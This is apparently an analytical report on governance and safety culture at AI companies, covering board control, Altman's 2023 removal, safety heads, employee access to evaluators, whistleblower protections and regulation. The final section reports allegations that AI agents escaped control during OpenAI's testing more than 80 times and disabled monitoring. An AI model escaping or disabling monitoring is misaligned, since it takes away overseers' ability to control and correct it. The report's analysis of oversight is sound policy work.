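The trustees also need scrutiny. There were four after Chris Stubbs, an astrophysicist, was appointed in October. The other three were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. All four are distinguished, but none made their name in AI safety, which the filing lists first among the trust's intended areas of expertise. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body rather than a safety body.

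The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee who might want a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with management. A cooling-off period of a year or two would remove most of that worry.

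#### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints and can replace the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to let OpenAI restructure. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, argued in court that the restructuring had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) describes the restructuring as leaving the non-profit's board without sole control of the business.

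When the arrangement began, nearly everyone on the foundation's board, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the foundation reviewed the company's leadership, its directors would mostly be reviewing themselves.

The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He could attend the company's board meetings but had no vote there. His committee can require safeguards and stop a release. Anthropic's trust has less power over a particular launch because it acts only through directors. Outsiders would learn much more about how the committee uses these powers if OpenAI published how often it had delayed a release or attached conditions to one.

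#### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have no body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Alphabet's management chooses who runs Google DeepMind, and Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of its votes. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair of Meta and has about 60% of the votes. SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power with him, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

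| Company | Who elects the board | Who could force out the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust and the founders, with the seventh seat needing both | A board majority, which the trust can't guarantee |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The company's board, or the foundation by replacing that board |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin holding most votes | Alphabet's management |
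| Meta | Its shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes | In practice, nobody without his consent |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's shareholders, with Musk in control | In practice, nobody without Musk's consent |

Founder control isn't always bad for safety, because a founder with a majority of votes can accept an expensive delay that ordinary shareholders would punish. But it also removes a check, because other shareholders can't outvote the founder. Reuters reports that Meta for years resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue.

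### The removal and return of Sam Altman

A board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to make the dismissal last. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying without examples that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Another senior executive told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety practices. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

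Staff may have supported Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had acted recklessly. They also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Any board that wants to remove a popular chief executive now faces employees with even more money at stake. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion.

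#### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. Two directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, oversaw the work. Both had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a few hundred words and did not release the rest.

According to the summary, the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust with Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The board had moved too quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI announced the same day that he would rejoin the board.

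That conclusion is narrow. A board may be free to keep a chief executive and still have good reasons to replace him. A fit and proper test sets a higher standard, since it requires that the person be suitable. The summary did not describe the conduct in question, so readers could not judge it for themselves. The Baker Panel, which BP had paid for, published far more.

The finding about safety is also less reassuring than it looks. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board could have dismissed him for misleading it rather than over a particular danger. The summary could then be accurate even though the company had a safety problem, because the board couldn't trust what it was told about safety processes.

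#### What the lawsuit added

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed much more. In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever also acknowledged relying heavily on second-hand information, much of it from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

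The case went to trial in April 2026. Several witnesses, including Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, described concerns that led to Altman's removal, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI*. Jurors also saw a 2022 memo in which Murati criticised Altman's leadership, and documents about his investments in companies that work with OpenAI. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited eight witnesses who had questioned Altman's honesty. Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

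Eight witnesses are a lot, but their accounts are not all independent. Musk's lawyers were looking for people who would damage Altman, and some of the critics had talked to one another or passed on the same stories. Sutskever and Murati also signed the staff letter that demanded his return. They may have thought the company would collapse without him, even if they also thought he was dishonest, but a reviewer would want to ask why they signed. The 2022 memo is better evidence in one respect, because Murati wrote it a year before the crisis and long before the lawsuit.

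The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether Altman is fit to lead, although Musk had asked the court to remove him from the board, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman* reports. The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the allegations of manipulation and a toxic culture remained largely unresolved.

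Outsiders therefore learned more from a competitor's failed lawsuit than from the review meant to establish the facts. A better review would have had a chair neither side had picked, published an account of the main incidents with Altman's answer to each, and stated whether the board had received accurate information about safety. WilmerHale may well have had the material to do the last two.

### Heads of safety

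A chief executive can appoint a well-known safety researcher and then ignore them, so a reviewer should find out how senior the post is, whom its holder reports to, whether they can stop a release, and how long people stay in it. OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads work on catastrophic risks from the company's models, is a useful example because OpenAI has filled the post several times.

| Head of preparedness | In post | What happened next |
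|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first jointly with Lilian Weng | July 2024 to 2025 | Weng left OpenAI in November 2024; Quiñonero Candela later led recruiting |
| Vacant | 2025 to February 2026 | OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 | |

Madry lasted nine months as OpenAI's head of preparedness, and Quiñonero Candela lasted about a year. Fortune (2025) reported on the vacancy, which had a salary of about $550,000. Altman called Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic, "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

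The salary shows that OpenAI considered the job important, or at least hard to fill, but the turnover suggests that the company gave it less importance. Someone who expects to hold a post for a year has little time to win an argument with the product side, and OpenAI was still releasing models during the months without a permanent head. The turnover may have had nothing to do with safety, however, so a reviewer could compare it with turnover among OpenAI's heads of research and product over the same years.

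The head of preparedness also has less power than the title suggests. OpenAI's leaders can decide on a release without the internal group that reviews risks, and the foundation's committee has the power to stop them. It therefore matters more whether the head of preparedness can take concerns directly to that committee than how much the job pays. Under EU banking law, a bank's head of risk has direct access to the board's non-executive members and cannot be removed without their approval. If OpenAI had had a similar rule, moving Madry would have required approval from people outside management.

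Anthropic has put founders in charge of overseeing its safety framework. Sam McCandlish was its first Responsible Scaling Officer, and Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. Both are among the seven founders who share the controlling vote, so no product manager could easily overrule them. But each of those founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR, and Kaplan was also Anthropic's chief science officer. A bank would not normally let the person responsible for developing its main product also be its head of risk. OpenAI's safety chief, by contrast, is more specialised but has less power.

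Reviewers can infer less from where an appointee used to work than they might expect. Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI could mean that OpenAI wanted someone with Anthropic's standards, or that it made a better offer. AI companies also have nothing like regulatory references, so if one of them had disciplined a safety manager for hiding a bad test result, the next employer might never hear about it.

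### The five criteria applied to an AI chief executive

An outsider can apply the ECB's criteria to the current chief executives using public evidence, though only some of them give clear answers.

Experience is the least helpful criterion, because nearly everyone who already runs an AI company would pass a rule requiring ten years in the industry. Experience managing dangerous technology seems more relevant. Musk might score best on that, having run a rocket company for more than two decades, yet the Future of Life Institute gave his AI company an F for governance. A reviewer would learn more from how a candidate had handled a particular hazard, for example by postponing a launch.

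Altman is the hardest case to judge on reputation. No court has found that he lied to his board, but a bank supervisor would not wait for a court to rule. It could ask to read WilmerHale's interviews, talk to Toner and Sutskever, and put the main allegations to Altman. Honesty towards the board is especially important at an AI company because part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what a new model can do.

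Conflicts of interest are easier to find. Altman has invested in companies that work with OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owns a very large stake in the company. His sister Daniela is its president and chairs its board, so she leads the board's supervision of her brother while also working under him. This need not rule either of them out. At a bank, supervisors would expect a plan for managing this conflict, such as having an independent director lead Dario Amodei's annual appraisal and chair any discussion of replacing him. They would also want evidence of independence of mind, which might come from an occasion when the siblings disagreed and the board had to decide.

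Time commitment gives the clearest result. Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, and holding an executive post at each would break the EU's limit for directors of large banks. A company could reply that a delegate runs the AI business day to day. The reviewer should then assess the delegate too, and ask which decisions still go to Musk.

To assess collective suitability, a reviewer looks at the whole board. In October 2026 Anthropic's board consisted of the Amodeis, an investor, and three people chosen by the trust, with one seat vacant. One of the three, Vas Narasimhan, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he knows what it is like to hold back a valuable product until the tests are finished. The other two, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, made their careers in streaming and corporate finance respectively. A supervisor might well ask Anthropic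 to fill the vacant seat with someone who could read a technical safety report and find its weak points without management's help.

Public evidence tells outsiders much more about conflicts of interest, time commitments and the make-up of the board than about whether someone is honest or will listen to bad news. Those two traits would matter most in a crisis.

### Should governments vet AI leaders?

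The argument for vetting leaders is that a few people make decisions that could harm millions, who had no say in choosing them. Shareholders can't remove Zuckerberg, and OpenAI's directors failed to remove Altman. A regulator could see personnel files and interview former colleagues, which no rating group can do.

Political control is the most serious danger. "Reputation" and "independence of mind" are vague enough for a government to use them against someone it dislikes. If a chief executive refused to supply a system for mass surveillance, officials could delay approval of their successor until the company found someone more compliant. Banks face this risk too, but AI companies control what millions of people read and what armies can buy, so governments have more to gain from choosing their leaders.

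Vetting can also protect the people already in charge. New rules often exempt current office-holders, and large companies can afford lawyers and wait out delays. An experience requirement would favour people who had worked at existing companies, since hardly anyone else has trained a frontier model. Approval might make a chief executive harder to criticise, because the company could point out that the regulator had approved them.

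A ban might not end a founder's control. If a regulator found Zuckerberg unfit to be chief executive, he could still use his votes to elect a board that appointed someone who would follow his wishes. Banking regulators deal with this by also vetting anyone who wants to buy a large stake in a bank. Doing the same for AI companies would mean deciding who may own them, which is a much bigger step than checking an executive's background.

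Governments could start with the less dangerous parts of banking regulation, which don't let officials choose a chief executive. They could require each AI company to name the person responsible for each major risk, say who can overrule that person, and give a reason when a head of safety leaves. Employers could exchange references that disclose serious breaches of safety rules, with a right of reply for the person concerned. These measures would also have been useful in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff had to decide whom to support without knowing what the board thought Altman had done.

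A power to reject candidates would need stronger protections: a regulator that ministers cannot instruct, written reasons, short deadlines and a right of appeal to a court. The record of bank vetting does not show that such a power would stop many bad appointments. The ECB's reassessments suggest that reviewing an appointment again when new facts emerge may do more good, provided the regulator does not depend on the company to report those facts.

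## Can employees speak freely to reviewers?

An outsider who doesn't want to rely on a company for facts about its leaders has to get them from its staff. Interviews matter more for judging culture than for judging a model. A tester can run a model to see what it will do, but there may be no record that an engineer kept quiet at a launch meeting because the last person to object lost their project. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees also help evaluators find their blind spots.

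Interviews are also the easiest evidence to spoil. A company can spoil one just by making the employee wonder who will hear what they said, and it may do this by accident, for example by sending a lawyer to sit in. Hiding a bad test result is harder because the company has to withhold or falsify a file, and someone may notice. A spoiled interview is also harder to redo than a botched test, because an employee who has given a guarded answer will probably give the same one again.

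### Who can talk to the evaluators

Two companies took in embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, and Anthropic's arrangement is the more open one. It encourages staff to treat METR's six researchers like colleagues who work on model risks, so an engineer can presumably answer their questions without asking a manager first.

Employees are encouraged to speak, but no reported term protects those whose remarks end up in a critical report. Staff may also assume that the invitation covers only the risks of models, not a complaint that careful people never get promoted. The day before Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reported.

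OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo Research may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. An employee OpenAI hasn't selected therefore can't discuss a worry with Apollo in detail without the company finding out.

Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or there is independent proof. The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, but it affects evidence about culture more than other evidence. Apollo may find a failed test in a log, but there is probably no log showing that people on a team are afraid to object. If a report listed many cases where OpenAI refused to confirm what staff said, that would itself be a warning.

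Von Arx also objects that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. Old messages are useful because people wrote them before they knew a reviewer would ask about the subject. A reviewer could compare them with what the same people say in interviews. But staff might write less freely if outsiders could read everything, so a search limited to one disputed launch might be better than full access.

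OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not yet on the list, and can get official statements about things they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's announcement, which also lists discussions with "the researchers and engineers responsible for the work" among the resources OpenAI will provide. This partly answers the complaint that assessors can reach too few people. It doesn't protect employees' privacy, because an assessor who wants to talk to a worried employee still has to give OpenAI that person's name.

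### The security case for limits

Companies have good reasons to be careful about what employees tell reviewers, since their engineers know things that would be very valuable to a competitor and evaluators often work with several developers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from METR partly for this reason, although Anthropic says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's team at Anthropic also works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

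Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) lists its security controls, which include restricting most logins to approved devices and letting researchers see records only from models they have permission to study. These controls can protect files, but they can't make an evaluator forget a secret training method that an engineer mentions in conversation.

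Reuters reported that some information is both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over what evaluators can publish. Reviewers of safety culture should face this problem less often. They need to know who objected to a launch, who overruled them and what happened next, and they can usually learn this without hearing how the model works. A company could therefore let any employee talk to reviewers and restrict only the subjects they discuss. It would have to trust employees to respect those limits in private interviews, but it already trusts them not to reveal its secrets to friends at other companies.

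### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni, who had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, both linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post by Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

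Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers' open letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

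Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT staff to remove it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that, according to the letter, she had clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told an executive about it.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying that an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe it. The company told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once,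 and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The word "beyond" implies that the work with evaluators was at least part of the company's case. That doesn't make the dismissals retaliation, since an employee can talk to an evaluator for good reasons and still reveal something they shouldn't. The researchers' letter says they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. If so, there should be messages that prove it. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, a normal policy that often protects the employee. But an independent lawyer acceptable to both sides could read the investigation file and report only whether the evidence supported the company's reasons and whether contact with METR had counted against anyone.

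One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but this has not happened. Two weeks after the researchers published their letter, METR reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents, and in November OpenAI included METR among its four assessors.

The three dismissed employees also warned that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". This is harder to check, because the three no longer work at OpenAI and its current staff have said little in public. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI was entirely right. Colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so it is easiest to avoid evaluators altogether.

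The letter therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and called the quality of these rules a key early test. Writing clear rules would take the company little effort, and outsiders could read them.

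### What protects staff who talk

A non-disparagement agreement can silence former employees even if they have no secrets to reveal. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong one when he left OpenAI in 2024, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI promised not to take back former employees' vested shares and released most of them from these agreements.

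Confidentiality agreements are now the bigger obstacle. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

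California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. The table compares it with the bill before Congress and with the rules for US nuclear plants.

| | Who has protection | Whom they can tell | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | California's attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself |
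| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Federal authorities, Congress or the company | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
| US nuclear rules | Employees of plant operators and their contractors | The NRC, their employer or Congress | Nuclear safety concerns and suspected violations |

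None of the three lists includes private evaluators. This doesn't matter at a nuclear plant, because the inspector works for the regulator. But METR and Apollo are private organisations, so SB 53 could protect an employee who tells the attorney general about a danger but not one who tells METR the same thing.

SB 53 also sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A complaint that managers punish people for delaying launches would seldom qualify unless the employee could connect it to a danger of that size. The burden of proof is more favorable to employees. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also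 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

The federal bill would protect more people in more situations, but it has not passed since Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

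Companies can promise more than the law requires. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published parts of theirs. Publishing the policy did not prevent the dispute in October, because a policy that protects people who raise concerns doesn't settle disagreements about how they handled information. A reviewer should check whether the policy explicitly allows staff to talk to outside evaluators, and whether it covers honest mistakes about what is confidential.

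### How nuclear regulators test for fear

The NRC uses the term "safety conscious work environment" for a workplace where people feel free to raise concerns with their managers or the regulator. It tests for this at ordinary plants as well as those in trouble. About every two years, a team of inspectors examines how well each plant finds and fixes its problems, partly by interviewing workers.

Reviewers ask workers whether and how they would report a safety problem, and whether they know of anyone who suffered for raising one. The question about other people is easier to answer honestly because a worker can describe a colleague's experience without admitting to being afraid. If workers say they would tell their supervisor but never use the confidential channel, the channel may not be as confidential as the company thinks.

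NRC rules let inspectors consult workers privately, and any worker can approach an inspector in private during an inspection. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are almost the opposite for anyone not on the approved list. Workers can also take a concern directly to the NRC at any time, and a plant's owner can't use a severance agreement to stop them. The NRC can then look for patterns in the complaints. A rise in complaints from one department might mean that it has more problems, or that people there have given up on the internal channels.

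When the NRC finds that people are afraid to speak up, it can send the company a public letter and require a plan to fix the problem. It sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority in 2016 about the operations department at its Watts Bar plant, where operators did not feel free to raise concerns. In a more serious case in 1996, the NRC ordered the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut to hire an independent third party to oversee how it dealt with employees' concerns. The owner paid the third party, but the NRC had to approve the choice. An AI company could voluntarily accept a similar arrangement, with its evaluators jointly approving the third party.

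### A sound interview design

The reviewer should choose interviewees at random from a full list of staff. Suppose 200 people build and test a company's models, and 20 of them know of a colleague who suffered for objecting to a launch. If the reviewer picks 30 people at random, the chance of missing all 20 is about 3%. If the company picks the 30, it could easily miss all 20 without any bad intent, for example by choosing people who are good at explaining their work to visitors.

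Random selection works less well for rare events. If only four of the 200 know about the case, a random sample of 30 will miss all four about half the time. So the reviewer also needs a way for people to get in touch uninvited, such as a phone number and an encrypted address that don't run through the company's systems. People who use it will tend to have complaints, so the reviewer should follow up on what they say but leave them out of any percentages.

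Before interviews start, the company should tell all staff in writing that they may talk to the named reviewers without permission. The notice should list the few subjects that are off limits, such as customer data and unreleased training methods, and promise that nobody will lose their job for an honest mistake. The reviewers should stop anyone who starts to discuss a forbidden subject and report any serious leak without naming the person. This would address the main security concern, and staff would not have to guess the rules.

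Managers, company lawyers and HR staff should not be in the room during interviews, but employees should be able to bring their own lawyer or a friend. The company should not see the interview schedule. Interviewing many people helps, because then talking to the reviewer doesn't mark anyone as a critic. The reviewer can start with a specific event, such as the last launch that someone wanted to delay, and ask what happened to that person before asking whether the interviewee would do the same.

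Reports should describe groups, as in "Eleven of the 30 people interviewed, from five teams, knew of someone who had suffered for objecting." Readers learn a lot from this sentence, and it doesn't expose anyone. A quotation is riskier, even without a name, because colleagues may recognise a turn of phrase or realise that only two people attended the meeting it mentions. The reviewer should publish an identifiable story only if the person who could be identified agrees after seeing the exact wording. The company can correct factual errors and add a reply, but the reviewer should not need the company to confirm a statement before publishing it.

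Finally, the reviewer should check what happened to the employees who talked. The reviewer should keep a list of them outside the company and contact them privately after six and 12 months to ask about their pay, projects and appraisals. Those the company knows have talked, such as an evaluator's official contact, are the most exposed to retaliation. The company could agree in advance to give written reasons if it dismisses or demotes any of them, and to let an independent person check those reasons against the employee's file. Apollo's project at OpenAI is due to last only four months, so it may end before the next round of promotions and bonuses.

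## What can regulators and courts force companies to reveal?

METR and Apollo Research see what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show them. A regulator or a court can demand records that a company would rather keep private, and can punish it for lying about them. The main legal routes differ in what a company must disclose and who gets to see it.

| Route | What it can reach | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
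| EU AI Act | Documents about managing severe risks, perhaps including staff surveys and incentive schemes | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public |
| State laws on frontier AI | Safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents and, in Illinois from 2028, audits | The public for frameworks; mostly officials for incidents |
| Subpoena from an attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony about a possible breach of the law | Investigators, unless they sue |
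| Lawsuit | Internal messages and sworn testimony that bear on the claims | Both sides' lawyers, and the public if the evidence comes up in open court |
| Securities law | Top executives' pay, conflicts of interest, voting control and major risks | Everyone |

Personnel files are most likely to come out through a subpoena or a lawsuit, and only if an official or a judge thinks they matter to the case.

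### Europe's measure on risk culture

The closest thing to a legal duty to have a good safety culture comes from the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025). Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In Measure 8.3 of the chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture" among the people responsible for managing severe risks. The measure gives seven examples of what would indicate one:

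- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks have enough independence to be unbiased.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff understand the framework, know how to raise concerns and are comfortable doing so.
- People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
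- The company tells workers about its whistleblowing policy every year.
- The company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about severe risks.

This list is better than those in most companies' own frameworks. It covers incentives, and its examples of retaliation include demotion and negative evaluations, which a reviewer could check only by looking at employees' careers. But the indicators are only examples, and the last two are joined by "and/or", so a company could miss several and still argue that it had kept its promise. The code also sets no figure for how many staff should feel comfortable.

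Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which commits it to a healthy risk culture. The Future of Life Institute later gave xAI an F for governance. Meta refused to sign any of the code. It still has to obey the AI Act, but the Act doesn't mention culture, so officials would have a weaker reason to ask Meta for a staff survey.

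The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies, and its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request the documents the law requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

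That last power would be useful if a company had edited its staff survey results to look better. The AI Office could ask for the original answers, and the company would risk a fine if it left out the unfavorable ones. An evaluator can ask for the same records but cannot penalize the company. The public might never hear about the exchange, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

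### State laws on frameworks and audits

California's SB 53 requires large frontier AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Most of the required contents are procedures, such as testing models, setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. The company must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out these procedures. The law doesn't require companies to disclose anything about hiring, pay, promotion or whether staff feel able to object.

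SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal obligations. A company must follow its published framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promises staff a route to the board and the company blocks it, the attorney general may have a case. A company that promises nothing specific faces less legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to remove the kind of detailed passages that earned companies good marks from SaferAI.

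Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group could publicise its complaint, but it couldn't use the law to make OpenAI hand over the records that would settle the dispute.

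New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also relies on published frameworks. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reports indirectly help outsiders assess culture, because they record what the company knew before its staff had time to agree on an explanation.

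Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law of this kind. If the auditors measure each company against its own framework, they will examine only the governance that the company chose to describe there. They could ask for the minutes of a launch decision to see whether the right committee approved it, but they would have little reason to ask what later happened to a committee member who voted no, unless the framework included a commitment about that.

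### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company whose directors the foundation appoints. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls July's attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This claim about safety culture is now before a judge, although the state doesn't have to prove it as a separate offence.

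The two legal claims rest on laws that are older and broader than any AI law. One claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state will argue that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

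#### The evidence about culture

The state infers OpenAI's culture mostly from what the company did. It alleges that OpenAI:

- deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew could carry out cyberattacks
- assured the public that it kept these tests under strict control
- "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped
- broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak

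A reviewer would draw very different conclusions from an ignored warning than from a missed one. If a manager read the warning and carried on because a deadline was close, that is direct evidence of the company's priorities. If nobody saw it, the fault may lie in poor monitoring, and the reviewer would have to find out whether someone had asked for better monitoring and been refused. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

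OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had published 19 cases by mid-October, so an official with subpoena power learned of far more than the public had, although the two figures may not count the same things. International Business Times UK points out that the 80 are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

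Little else seems to have come from inside the company. The state makes its allegations on "information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but can't yet prove them. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also mentions that agents working inside OpenAI had disabled monitoring, but OpenAI had already disclosed this. So far, the suit tells outsiders what California suspects about OpenAI's culture, but little that they couldn't have worked out from published reports.

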